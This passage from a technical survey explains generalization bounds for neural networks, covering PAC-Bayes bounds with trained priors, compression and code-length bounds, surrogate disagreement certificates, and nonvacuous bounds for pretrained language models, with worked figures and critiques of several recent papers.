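Inverting this with δ′ = 0.01 raises the estimate by only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. The two failure probabilities add up to 3.5%, so the final bound holds with 96.5% confidence. Testing 150,000 networks on 55,000 images takes more than eight billion classifications, compared with 1.1 million for the original training, which made 20 passes through the data.

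The bound for the network with 471,000 weights was 16.1% (see the table above). Its KL divergence was 5,144 nats, or about 0.01 nats per weight, so most weights stayed nearly as uncertain as they were under the prior. The largest network had five times as many weights, but its KL divergence was only two-thirds higher and its bound was 22.3%. A bound based on the number of weights would have risen far more.

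However, the noise raised the error rate on the test images from 1.8% for the original network to 3.4% for the randomized one, and the guarantee covers only the randomized network. Dziugaite and Roy checked that the original weights lie closer to the center of Q than a typical draw does, which makes it plausible, but doesn't prove, that the guarantee also holds for the original network.

Dziugaite and Roy's working hypothesis was that ordinary training finds good solutions only where a large volume of nearly equally good solutions surrounds them. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed a similar idea, "flat minima", in 1997. The bounds confirm that such regions exist near the networks in the experiment, although Dziugaite and Roy had to move the center somewhat to get the tightest bounds. They leave open whether training must end up in such a region.

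### Priors trained on part of the data

Most of those 5,144 nats come from the difference between random weights and useful ones. A prior concentrated on weights that already classify digits well would avoid that contribution. The prior must not depend on the examples used to compute the bound, but it may depend on other examples.

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, into two halves. They trained a network on one half and centered the prior on that network. They then trained the posterior on all 60,000 images, starting from the prior. They computed the bound using only the 30,000 images that had not been used to build the prior, so n was 30,000 and the theorem applied without correction.

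They also tried new training objectives. One comes from a sharper version of Pinsker's inequality:

R(Q) ≤ ( √(R̂(Q) + c/2) + √(c/2) )²

where c is the right side of the Langford–Seeger–Maurer form. It beats McAllester's form when the risk is below 25%. The table gives their results with this objective, on all ten digits of MNIST and on CIFAR-10. The errors come from test images, and the prior's error is that of the network at its center.

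| Network | Center of the prior | Prior's error | Randomized classifier's error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | Random weights | 87.9% | 9.2% | 31.6% |
| Fully connected, MNIST | Trained on half the images | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Convolutional, MNIST | Random weights | 94.8% | 5.1% | 21.7% |
| Convolutional, MNIST | Trained on half the images | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 15 layers, CIFAR-10 | Trained on half the images | 16.9% | 16.7% | 21.7% |
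| 15 layers, CIFAR-10 | Trained on 70% of the images | 14.9% | 14.6% | 18.1% |

Training the prior reduced the fully connected network's KL divergence from about 8,300 nats to about 30, and its bound from 31.6% to 2.8%. But the prior's network already had an error of 2.0%, and the posterior did no better. Almost all the learning on MNIST happened during the prior's training, which the theorem doesn't cover. The other 30,000 images then served much like a test set.

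Testing the convolutional prior's network on those 30,000 images might have given a tighter bound. Suppose it misclassified 1.04% of them, its error rate on the official test set. For a single fixed model, kl(R̂(h)‖R(h)) is at most ln(1/δ)/n with probability at least 1 − δ. At the same 96.5% confidence, this would limit the network's error to 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for the PAC-Bayes bound, and the guarantee would apply to a network with no added noise.

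On CIFAR-10 the posterior could improve more on the prior, but moving it further from the prior raised the bound. With nine layers and a prior trained on half the images, the prior's network had an error of 25.2%. One objective let the posterior move further away, which cut the error to 23.1% but gave a bound of 37.3%. McAllester's form kept the posterior close to the prior and gave an error of 25.4% and a bound of 29.0%, so choosing the classifier with the lower bound would have meant choosing the one with the higher error.

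The bounds are still valid limits on the final classifier's error on new images, wherever its ability came from, but they give little insight into why the prior's network generalizes.

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues also used the bound to choose among training settings. Picking the best of many runs requires another union bound, which would add ln(number of settings)/30,000 to c. Even for 42 million settings, this term is only about 0.0006, which they note would hardly change their results.

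Training the prior on the entire sample is harder to justify. Dziugaite and Roy tried it in 2018 with a differentially private algorithm, which limits how much any one example can influence the prior, and added a correction to the bound. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues note that privacy had been established only in the limit of infinite training, not for finite runs. On the fully connected architecture, the approach's tightest error bound was 21%, for a classifier with 12% error.

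### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has tried to get a well-placed prior without setting data aside. *Certifying Deep Network Risks and Individual Predictions with PAC-Bayes Loss* (NeurIPS 2025) proposes a "localized" prior that concentrates softly around the weights that standard training favors. It reports bounds that are typically within three percentage points of the test error, on tasks up to the scale of ImageNet. For networks that follow neural tangent kernel theory, in which a very wide network behaves almost like a linear model during training, it also proves that the bound shrinks as network width and sample size increase.

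If those figures hold up, they are a big step beyond small images of digits. Any localized prior needs to be checked for independence from S, because the weights that training favors normally depend on the training data. One valid approach is to define the prior in terms of the data distribution D, which doesn't depend on the sample, and then bound the KL divergence without knowing the prior exactly. Guy Lever and colleagues did this in 2013. When applied to the classifiers from Dziugaite and Roy's 2018 work, their bound was 26% for one with a 12% error and 100% for one with a 6% error.

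On CIFAR-10, the lowest bound that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues reported was 16.7%, for a classifier with a 14.8% error. Newer methods start from much better networks. Bazinet and colleagues, who use a simpler surrogate network, reached 17.4% for a network with a 5.8% error. *Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) reported 12.4% for a ResNet-50 with a 4.3% error. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, its bound was 44.6% and the error was 19.4%.

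Their bound is computable and informative, but it isn't a PAC-Bayes bound. They divide the training images into five parts and train five extra networks, each with a different part left out. They then classify each left-out image by the labels of its nearest neighbors in that network's last hidden layer. The bound adds up three rates: how often this nearest-neighbor rule is wrong, how often it disagrees with the extra network, and how often the extra network disagrees with the final one. The last rate requires additional unlabeled images. For the ResNet-50, the three rates are 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2%, and statistical margins raise the total to 12.4%.

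The nearest-neighbor step helps diagnose what the network has learned, but it can only loosen the bound. The missing part has labels, so one could count the extra network's mistakes on it directly. The resulting error rate can't exceed the sum of the first two rates.

Göring and colleagues also offer a reason why PAC-Bayes works poorly on modern networks. When they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the weights of a ResNet-18, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 67%. The nearest-neighbor rule on the same noisy network still reached 84%. The final layer seems to be especially sensitive to noise, which loosens a bound whose posterior covers all the weights.

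Another paper from October 2026 fails the test. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (Vashishtha, 2026) reports bounds of 8.8–9.4% for convolutional networks on MNIST, regardless of network size. Its prior is a distribution over possible data distributions. Training maps each data distribution to a network, so this prior also defines a prior over networks. Applying the same map to two distributions cannot increase the KL divergence between them, so the divergence between two distributions over networks is at most the divergence between the corresponding distributions over data distributions.

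Vashishtha computes that larger divergence by dividing the space of images into 256 cells and counting the images in each. But merging images into cells is also a form of processing, so the result may be smaller than the true divergence, while the bound requires a number at least as large. The paper states that the exact value is the supremum over all possible divisions. The formula gives zero for a single cell and, with the uniform base distribution that the paper uses, grows without limit as the cells get finer.

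The mistake is visible in the results. The reported margin is 8.7 percentage points for all six networks, from a linear classifier with 7,850 weights to a network with 4.2 million. Since the margin depends only on how many images fall in each cell, shuffling the labels would not change it. Dziugaite and Roy's network trained on random labels had a training error of 0.7%. Adding 8.7 points would put the limit on its test error at about 9%, but its test error was 51%, so the margin doesn't give a valid bound.

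### A simple task with no good PAC-Bayes bound

Valid PAC-Bayes bounds can also be too large to be useful on easy problems. In *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (2020), Roi Livni and Shay Moran consider the task of learning a cutoff on a line, where numbers above the cutoff get one label and numbers below it get the other. The class of cutoffs has VC dimension 1, and a modest sample is enough to learn the cutoff well. They prove that for every algorithm that learns this task, some data distribution makes the PAC-Bayes bound arbitrarily large, even though a cutoff exists that classifies all the data correctly.

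A simple example shows how this can happen when the prior is fixed in advance. Suppose half the data sit at a point just below the true cutoff and the other half at a point just above it. Any cutoff outside the gap between these points is wrong half the time, so a posterior with an error below 25% must put more than half its probability inside the gap. For any prior, we can choose a gap with as little prior probability as we like, which makes the KL divergence as large as we like. Livni and Moran's theorem is stronger because it also covers priors designed with full knowledge of the data distribution.

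The theorem is about the worst distribution for each algorithm, so it does not imply that PAC-Bayes bounds are loose for a particular network on photographs. It also doesn't rule out priors trained on part of the data. For example, one can fit a cutoff to half the examples and use it as both prior and posterior. The KL divergence is then zero, and the other half of the examples can be used to test the cutoff.

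The theorem also assumes numbers of unlimited precision. If the inputs are 32-bit numbers, there are only about 2³² distinct cutoffs, so a uniform prior over them keeps the KL divergence to at most about 22 nats. With 10,000 examples, no training errors and δ = 0.01, binary KL inversion then bounds the error at 0.3%.

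## How a short description of a network limits its error

Writing down one of the 2³² cutoffs takes 32 bits, or about 22 nats, since one bit equals ln 2, or 0.69, nats. Similarly, if a fixed decoder can rebuild a model, such as a neural network, from a code of L bits, the model's KL divergence from a suitable prior is at most L ln 2 nats, however many weights it has.

### From codes to a bound

A code gives each model its own string of bits, or codeword. In a prefix code, no codeword is the beginning of another. If 01 is a codeword, for example, then 011 can't be one. This rule lets a decoder that reads one bit at a time detect the end of each codeword.

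Kraft's inequality limits how many short codewords a prefix code can have. If L(h) is the length of model h's codeword, then

sum over all h of 2^(−L(h)) ≤ 1

Shalev-Shwartz proves this with coin tosses in *IML Lecture 5*. Someone tosses a fair coin, writes down 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and stops as soon as the record matches a codeword. The probability of stopping at a given codeword of L bits is 2^(−L). The tosses can stop at only one codeword, so these probabilities add up to at most 1.

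That makes them suitable as unequal shares of δ. If model h gets a failure probability of δ · 2^(−L(h)), the total is at most δ, and Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every model in the code at once,

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( (L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

The textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014) presents this kind of result as a formal justification of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. But how simple a network is depends on the code used to describe it. Any network has a one-bit codeword in some code, so the bound holds only if we choose the code before drawing S.

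This is also a PAC-Bayes bound. Let the prior be P(h) = 2^(−L(h))/Z, where Z is the sum in Kraft's inequality, and let the posterior put all its probability on one model. The KL divergence is then ln(1/P(h)), which is at most L(h) ln 2 because Z is at most 1. With such a point-mass posterior, the guarantee covers a single network with no added noise. The sharper kl form also applies:

kl( R̂(h) ‖ R(h) ) ≤ ( L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ) ) / n

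Ordinary computer files don't form a prefix code, because one file can be the beginning of another. The usual fix is to spend a few more bits on the file's length. Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, suggest treating all lengths up to 2⁷² bits as equally likely, which adds 72 bits. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, give a file of L bits a weight proportional to 2^(−L)/L², which adds 2 log₂ L bits, or about 21 for a file of 1,400 bits. (For arbitrary files these weights add up to π²/6 instead of 1, so a strict accounting needs one more bit.)

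Lotfi and colleagues define their prior through Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the model. No algorithm can compute this length in general, but any program that outputs the model is at least that long, so using its length gives a looser but still valid bound. A verifier can therefore count the bits in a given program without proving that it is the shortest.

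### How many bits a useful bound allows

The CIFAR-10 training set has n = 50,000 images. For the margin to be at most ten percentage points, L ln 2 + ln(1/δ) can be at most 2 × 50,000 × 0.1², or 1,000 nats. With δ = 0.01, the description can be at most about 1,400 bits, or 180 bytes, long. For a network with ten million weights, that is about one bit per 7,000 weights.

The allowance grows roughly with the square of the margin. A margin of one point allows fewer than 8 bits, while a margin of 50 points allows about 36,000. The allowance also grows roughly in proportion to the number of training examples, and ImageNet's 1.28 million training images allow about 37,000 bits for a ten-point margin.

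The kl form allows a longer description for the same bound when the network makes few mistakes on S. With no training errors, a 10% error bound on CIFAR-10 allows a description of about 7,600 bits, which is still less than one kilobyte.

### What counts toward the length

Anything that somebody chose after seeing S counts toward the code length. Anything fixed beforehand can go into the decoder at no cost.

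Compression methods usually quantize the trained numbers, replacing each with the nearest of a few permitted levels. The codeword must then specify each number's level. It must also include any scale factors that convert the levels into weights and, if training determined the levels, the codebook that lists them.

Lotfi and colleagues use arithmetic coding, which gives common levels shorter codes than rare ones. For d numbers and k levels, their code takes at most

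⌈d · H⌉ + k · (16 + ⌈log₂ d⌉) + 2 bits

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up and H is the entropy, the average number of bits per number that an ideal code needs. Each level takes 16 bits for its value and ⌈log₂ d⌉ bits to record how often it occurs. With 500 numbers, seven levels and an entropy of 2 bits, the numbers take 1,000 bits and the codebook and frequencies take another 175.

Choices among settings also add to the description length. Picking the best of H options from a list fixed in advance adds log₂ H bits. Keeping the best result from a thousand random seeds therefore adds ten bits, while a single seed fixed beforehand adds none. In the example above, choosing d from a range up to 500,000 adds 19 bits, and choosing among eight learning rates adds three. With 21 bits to mark the length, the total is about 1,220 bits, which gives a margin of 9.2 points on 50,000 images.

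The decoder can contain the network's architecture, its random initial weights, the decompression software and any weights learned from other data. A network of any size therefore adds nothing to the description length if it was finished before anyone drew S. The easiest way to cheat is to write the decoder after seeing S.

### Compressing layers that tolerate noise

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, started from the observation that trained networks tolerate noise. They trained VGG-19, a 19-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10, then added random noise to the input of one layer at a time. The noise vector was 10% as long as the input vector. The relative error shrank quickly through the later layers. Norm-based bounds don't account for this shrinkage because they are calculated from the worst case at every layer.

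Arora and colleagues' compression method produces errors that look like random noise. For each layer's weight matrix, it generates k random matrices with entries of +1 and −1, multiplies each one entry by entry with the weight matrix, and adds up the products to get one number per random matrix. The decoder rebuilds the layer by multiplying each random matrix by its number and averaging the results. The random matrices don't depend on the data, so they are part of the decoder (as a "helper string"), and only the k numbers count toward the description's length.

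Suppose the compressed network g has q such numbers with r possible values each, and its output scores stay within γ of those of the original network f on every training example. With high probability,

R(g) ≤ R̂_γ(f) + O( √( q log r / n ) )

R̂_γ(f) is the training error, except that it also counts an example as wrong if the correct class's score exceeds the next-highest score by γ or less.

In VGG-19, the method reduced a layer with 2.4 million weights to about 23,000 effective parameters, or 1%. But it increased the count in early layers, in one case from 590,000 weights to about 3.5 million effective parameters, far more than the 50,000 training images can support. These counts also leave out constants, logarithms and the dependence on depth. In the version for fully connected networks, the missing factor includes 72 times the square of the depth, or about 26,000 for 19 layers. The resulting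 bound was still many orders of magnitude smaller than the norm-based ones, but it was too large to certify the network's error.

### Pruning: the first nonvacuous bounds on ImageNet

Zhou and colleagues ran standard compression software instead of analyzing the layers. On MNIST they used LeNet-5, a small convolutional network with 431,000 weights. They pruned it, setting all but 1.5% of the weights to zero, and quantized the remaining ones to 16 levels. The compressed network took 8.1 KiB (one KiB is 8,192 bits). The remaining weights take up 3.2 KiB at 4 bits each, so most of the code is used to store their positions.

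Zhou and colleagues then reduced the effective size to 6.2 KiB by replacing the single codeword with a Gaussian posterior around the decoded weights. This lowers the KL divergence because the network tolerates small shifts in its weights. The resulting guarantee bounds the error of the noisy network at 46%.

For ImageNet, a compressed version of MobileNet, an architecture designed for phones, had an effective size of 350 KiB and a training error of 35%. This gave an error bound of 96.5%, which is only slightly below the 99.9% error of random guessing among 1,000 classes. With five guesses allowed per image, the bound was 89%.

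Zhou and colleagues left biases and batch normalization parameters (trained numbers that rescale and shift each channel of a layer) out of the compressed size, treating them as a negligible fraction of the total. But they can take up a larger share of the file once the other weights are compressed. By a rough count, this MobileNet has 5,500 channels, each with a scale and an offset. At 32 bits per number, these add about 43 KiB and raise the bound to 97.4%. The bound remains nonvacuous, but a verifier would have to reject the original figure.

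Zhou and colleagues also estimated what a useful bound would require. If a network with 10% training error and 30% test error fit into 30 KiB, the kl form would bound its error at about 32%.

### Training in a random subspace

Lotfi and colleagues got much shorter codes by restricting the training itself. Instead of training all D weights and then discarding most of them, they trained only d numbers, w, and computed the weights as

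θ = θ₀ + Pw

where θ₀ holds the initial weights and P is a random matrix with D rows and d columns. The seed that generates θ₀ and P is part of the decoder. The code therefore has no positions to record, only the d numbers. After training w at full precision, Lotfi and colleagues continued training with quantized values, adjusting the levels at the same time, and then applied arithmetic coding.

A larger d lets the network fit the data better but lengthens the code. They tried a range of values and kept the one with the lowest bound, after adding the penalty for choosing among them. To make this practical for large networks, they built P from much smaller random matrices. Multiplying by an unstructured P takes on the order of d·D operations, while the fastest of their structured versions takes on the order of √(d·D).

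The table compares the resulting bounds, at 95% confidence, with those that Lotfi and colleagues list for the earlier pruning approach. FashionMNIST is a set of small pictures of clothing. In the last column, the initial weights were trained on a different set of images.

| Images | Pruning approach | Subspace, random initial weights | Code length | Subspace, pretrained initial weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
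| MNIST | 46% | 11.6% | 0.4 KiB | 9.0% |
| FashionMNIST | 91.6% | 32.8% | 0.8 KiB | 28.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 58.2% | 1.2 KiB | 35.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 94.6% | 4.1 KiB | 81.3% |
| ImageNet | 96.5% | 93.5% | 46.3 KiB | – |

(For ImageNet, the paper gives 93.5% in its tables and 94.1% in its text.)

Most of the improvement comes from the subspace. When Lotfi and colleagues replaced it with pruning but kept their quantization and coding, the encoded CIFAR-10 network grew from 1.2 to 57.8 KiB and the bound on its error rose to 100%.

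Pretraining lowers the bound because the decoder already contains useful weights, so the code only has to describe the changes to them. For CIFAR-10, the pretrained network was larger than the one trained from random weights, but its code was slightly shorter.

Lotfi and colleagues also trained initial weights on part of the same dataset and computed the bound on the rest, which gave error bounds of 16.6% on CIFAR-10 and 40.9% on ImageNet. As with the trained priors of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, almost all the learning happens before the bound applies. They found that the code describing the network becomes nearly empty, so the bound is little more than Hoeffding's inequality applied to held-out images.

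### Why random labels do not compress

A bound based on code length passes the random-label test that bounds based on network size failed. Lotfi and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with shuffled labels and got an error bound of 100% for every subspace dimension they tried. A short code could not fit the labels, and a code long enough to fit them was longer than the labels themselves.

If a network gives the right label for every training image, its code is also a compressed copy of the labels, because the decoder can run the network on the images to recover them. Writing down 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes 50,000 × log₂ 10, or about 166,000 bits. Very few sets of labels have a shorter description. At most one in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more, because there aren't enough shorter strings. A network that fits random labels perfectly therefore almost always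 needs a code of about 166,000 bits, which is 50,000 × ln 10 nats. With zero training error, the kl form then bounds the error at 1 − e^(−ln 10), or 90%, which is the error rate of random guessing.

Practical compression software shows the same effect less sharply. Zhou and colleagues trained a 56-layer network on CIFAR-10 with different proportions of random labels. They could remove half the weights from every version with almost no loss of training accuracy, even when all the labels were random. When they removed more than half, the networks trained on more random labels deteriorated faster. Being able to remove half the weights is therefore not evidence that a network has learned anything general.

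Code length also reflects how well an architecture suits the data. Lotfi and colleagues compared a convolutional network with a fully connected one, each with 500,000 weights, and found that the convolutional network had the shorter code on ordinary photographs. When they shuffled the pixels, it lost that advantage and had the worse bound. But the bounds favor smaller networks, even though larger ones usually generalize better in practice. Lotfi and colleagues suspect that better compression schemes might change this.

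### Describing a model by its training examples

Sample compression describes a model by a few of its training examples instead of its weights. Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth introduced the idea in 1986. It applies whenever a fixed procedure can rebuild the trained model from m of the n examples. For instance, a support vector machine's boundary depends only on the training points nearest to it, so retraining on those points alone gives the same classifier.

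The remaining n − m examples then serve as a test set. Because the algorithm chose the m examples after seeing all the data, the proof takes a union bound over every subset it might have chosen. For 100 out of 50,000 examples, this adds the natural log of the number of such subsets, about 718 nats. That is roughly ten bits per example, far fewer than the 24,576 bits needed to store a CIFAR-10 image, because the code only identifies which images to use. With the smaller terms included, the margin is about 8.6 percentage points at δ = 0.01.

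Pick-To-Learn, an algorithm by Dario Paccagnan and colleagues, makes this work for neural networks. It trains a network on a small subset, finds the remaining example on which the network does worst, adds it to the subset and trains again. It stops when the network does well enough on the rest or the subset reaches a set size. A theorem designed for the algorithm gives a bound that depends on the size of the subset plus the number of mistakes on the other examples, both of which are large when the problem is hard.

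### The network in use is not the compressed one

All the bounds on compressed networks limit the error of the compressed network g, but the company wants to sell the original network f. Arora and colleagues pointed out this weakness in their own paper. The two networks agree closely on the training examples, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they agree on new ones.

A bound of 58.2% from a code of 1.2 KiB implies that the compressed CIFAR-10 network misclassified about a third of its training images. On ImageNet, the same calculation gives a training error of roughly 70%, twice that of the network that Zhou and colleagues compressed, so the tighter bound applies to a much worse classifier. *Position* (2025), a critique of generalization measures, argues that a bound with such a high training error may measure the quality of the compression scheme rather than explain why the original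 network generalizes. This matters for a certificate, because the customer would receive a guarantee for a network that nobody wants to use. *Position* also found that the KL divergence hardly changed with the size of the training set, although a good measure should reflect how much easier learning becomes with more data. This does little harm to a certificate, because the margin still shrinks as n grows if the KL divergence stays constant.

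The company could deploy the compressed network if it is good enough. *Compression Implies Generalization* (Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2021) extended Arora and colleagues' bounds to the original network. This removes the objection in principle, but Arora and colleagues' bounds were too loose to certify a network.

The surrogate method of Bazinet and colleagues instead measures how often the target network f, which is the one in use, disagrees with a simpler surrogate h. Whenever f is wrong, either h is wrong too or the two disagree. The error of f is therefore at most the error of h plus the rate at which they disagree on new inputs. Estimating that rate doesn't require labels, because it only involves comparing the two networks' predictions.

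Their theorem for the zero-one loss states that if f and h disagree on k of m unlabeled examples drawn independently from D, then with probability at least 1 − δ over that draw,

R(f) ≤ R(h) + B(k, m, δ)

Here B(k, m, δ) is the binomial tail inversion, the largest disagreement rate p at which the probability of seeing k or fewer disagreements in m draws is at least δ. It serves the same purpose as Hoeffding's inequality but is tighter because it uses exact binomial probabilities. The basic version requires both f and h to be fixed without using the m examples. R(h) is unknown, so the final certificate replaces it with the surrogate's bound, and the failure probabilities of the two bounds add.

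The bound does not depend on the complexity of f. The network can have any architecture and number of weights, and the company can train it however it likes.

### Surrogates for image classifiers

Bazinet and colleagues set aside 10,800 MNIST images and 9,000 CIFAR-10 images to measure disagreement. The table gives their results, averaged over five runs, for surrogates with compression and PAC-Bayes bounds at 99% confidence.

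| Images and type of surrogate | Surrogate's test error | Surrogate's bound | Target's test error | Target's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, compression | 0.89% | 2.45% | 0.50% | 3.45% |
| MNIST, PAC-Bayes | 0.82% | 2.28% | 0.50% | 4.83% |
| CIFAR-10, compression | 14.95% | 20.15% | 5.84% | 35.06% |
| CIFAR-10, PAC-Bayes | 11.33% | 14.04% | 5.84% | 28.13% |

With Pick-To-Learn surrogates, the bounds for the targets were 3.9% on MNIST and 57.1% on CIFAR-10. (The lowest figures came from surrogates trained on random subsets, whose own bound is an ordinary held-out test.)

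The MNIST bounds are low enough for some practical uses. On CIFAR-10, disagreement adds about 15 points to the compression surrogate's bound. More unlabeled images would hardly reduce this, because at a disagreement rate of 14%, the statistical margin for 9,000 images is already less than one point. On MNIST, Bazinet and colleagues found little improvement beyond one or two thousand images.

Adding the disagreement rate to the surrogate's error causes much of the looseness. An image that the surrogate gets wrong and the target gets right counts twice, once as a surrogate error and once as a disagreement. The disagreement rate is at least R(h) − R(f), so the bound is at least 2R(h) − R(f), even with unlimited data. It can therefore be tight only if the surrogate is almost as accurate as the target. The lowest possible bound is about 24% for the CIFAR-10 compression surrogate, four times the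 target's actual error, and about 17% for the PAC-Bayes surrogate.

A surrogate that accurate would be hard to describe in a few hundred bits from scratch, but these surrogates were built from networks that had already been trained. For the compression bounds, Bazinet and colleagues trained a base network on 20% of the MNIST training data or 50% of the CIFAR-10 training data. They then trained a compressed adapter, a small set of numbers that modifies the frozen base network, on the remaining examples, and used those same examples to compute the surrogate's bound. The codes take 0.03 to 0.04 KiB, or around 300 bits. On CIFAR-10, the adapter improved the base network only marginally, if at all. The PAC-Bayes surrogates also started from trained networks, and their KL divergences were below 5 nats. In both cases, most of the surrogate's bound comes from testing the base network on examples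 it had not seen, and compression contributes little.

### Surrogates for two language models

Bazinet and colleagues also certified two small language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2, after training them to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. For these models, they trained the surrogates to imitate the targets on the unlabeled reviews, which should reduce disagreement. But the surrogate then depends on the examples used to measure disagreement, so the disagreement bound, too, needs a union bound over all possible surrogates, and the code length enters both parts of the certificate.

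The surrogates had codes of about 2 KiB. Their bounds used roughly 500,000 labeled reviews, plus another 2.8 million unlabeled reviews to measure disagreement. The main results use the Huber loss, which compares the model's probabilities with the correct answer and grows quadratically for small differences and linearly for larger ones. Its maximum in this experiment was 0.18. For DistilBERT, the bound on the target was 0.059, compared with a test loss of 0.012. For GPT-2, the bound was 0.152 and the test loss was 0.010. The GPT-2 bound is only just nonvacuous, because it is close to the maximum loss.

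GPT-2's target had a lower test loss than DistilBERT's, so the difference comes from the surrogates. GPT-2 is twice as large as DistilBERT, but its best adapter was about as long, and its surrogate's test loss was more than twice as high. Minimizing the bound favors a short code over an accurate surrogate because the code length counts twice. The bounds on the surrogates' error rates were 14.4% for DistilBERT and 25.1% for GPT-2. The bounds for both targets were higher but remained below 50%, the error rate of a coin flip.

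The disagreement theorem is also useful when neither model has an informative error bound. Companies often quantize a model to make it cheaper to run, and their customers may want to know whether this made it worse. Bazinet and colleagues quantized both language models to 4 bits per weight and, using the better of two quantization methods for each, got disagreement bounds of about 2%. If the original model's error rate were known, the quantized model's could be at most about two percentage points higher.

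## Bounds for pretrained language models

A review classifier suits a generalization bound well because each review is a separate example and the penalty for a mistake is limited. Pretraining, the main stage of a language model's training, has neither advantage. The model learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text from the tokens before it.

At each position, the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The usual loss is the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit, so a probability of 1/8 means a loss of 3 bits. GPT-2, a family of models OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of V = 50,257 tokens. Guessing uniformly among them gives a loss of log₂ V, or about 15.6 bits, at every position.

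All the bounds so far need a loss with a known range, but the log loss has no upper limit. If a model gives the right token a probability of one in a billion, its loss on that token is about 30 bits. The proof of Hoeffding's inequality also needs independent examples, and tokens are not independent, since "New" makes "York" more likely.

### Prediction smoothing

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* deals with the missing upper limit by changing the model slightly. The technique, prediction smoothing, mixes the model's probabilities p with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary:

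p′(token) = (1 − α) · p(token) + α/V

Every token now has a probability of at least α/V, so the loss never exceeds log₂(V/α). It always lies in an interval of length

Δ = log₂( 1 + (1 − α)V/α )

For GPT-2 with α = 0.1, Δ is 18.8 bits, and smoothing raises the loss on any one token by at most log₂(1/(1 − α)), or 0.15 bits. With α = 0.0001 that increase is almost zero, but Δ grows to 28.9 bits. The margin in the bound is proportional to Δ, so the best α balances the added loss against the size of the margin. α can be chosen after training, and choosing it from a list of eight values adds only three bits to the description length.

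The resulting guarantee covers the smoothed model. With α = 0.1, about one in ten tokens sampled from that model is picked at random from the whole vocabulary. A bound on the top-1 error, the share of positions where the model's most likely token is wrong, avoids this problem because that error already lies between 0 and 1 and needs no smoothing.

Since the log loss has no natural maximum, researchers in this area call a bound vacuous if it is no better than uniform guessing.

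### Documents as data points

The same work avoids the dependence between tokens by treating whole documents as the examples, with each document's loss averaged over its tokens. Documents can be independent draws from a source even though the tokens inside them are not. The drawback is a much smaller sample. OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training text, has about nine billion tokens but only about eight million documents.

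With α = 0.1, a margin of two bits then allows a description of about 260,000 bits, or 32 KiB. For the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million weights, that is one bit for every 475 weights. Training in a random subspace gave the best compression bounds for image classifiers but was not enough here on its own, so the researchers combined it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA).

LoRA restricts the change in a weight matrix to the product of two thin matrices. A matrix with 768 rows and 768 columns has 589,824 entries, but a rank-4 change to it takes only 6,144 numbers. The combined method, SubLoRA, generates all of these numbers from a shorter list w:

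θ = θ₀ + LoRA(Pw)

Here θ₀, P and the coding of w work as they did for the image classifiers, and w has between 5,000 and 200,000 entries. The table compares the best bounds for the smallest GPT-2 architecture.

| Training method | Bound, bits per token | Loss on validation text | Bound on top-1 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SubLoRA | 12.12 | 10.53 | 96.41% |
| LoRA only | 13.09 | 11.21 | 100% |
| Random subspace only | 14.59 | 13.85 | 96.52% |
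| Ordinary training | 70.76 | 4.35 | 100% |
| Uniform guessing | 15.62 | 15.62 | 99.99% |

These were the first nonvacuous bounds for pretrained language models, but the certified SubLoRA model was very poor and mostly produced ungrammatical strings of common words. A loss of 4.35 bits corresponds to choosing among about 20 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 10.53 bits to choosing among about 1,500.

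The bounds depend on structure in the text. When the researchers shuffled the tokens within each training sequence, the top-1 error bound became vacuous. They also trained larger models, with up to 849 million weights, and got bounds of 11.95 to 12.10 bits. They conclude that larger models are more compressible. However, these bounds improved by less than 0.2 bits and the top-1 bounds barely changed, although the larger models received less tuning.

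Computing the average loss on all nine billion tokens takes three days on eight graphics processors, so the researchers used 10,000 random documents instead, which took 45 minutes on one processor. To account for the sampling error, they added a second Hoeffding margin, which is about 0.23 bits at 95% confidence and α = 0.1.

Another option is to cut the dataset into pieces of 1,024 tokens and draw pieces at random. This makes the draws independent, but the guarantee only extends to other pieces of the same dataset. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, sample text this way for GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2B. They attach a second network that re-expresses the model's internal activity as a few active features, and their margin depends on the number of features in use, not the number of weights. But because they fix both networks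 before drawing the text, Hoeffding's inequality for a single model already applies, and they concede that it gives a tighter bound.

### Tokens as data points

*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang et al., 2024) bounds generalization using tokens as the data points, without assuming that they are independent. Nine billion tokens are a far better sample than eight million documents.

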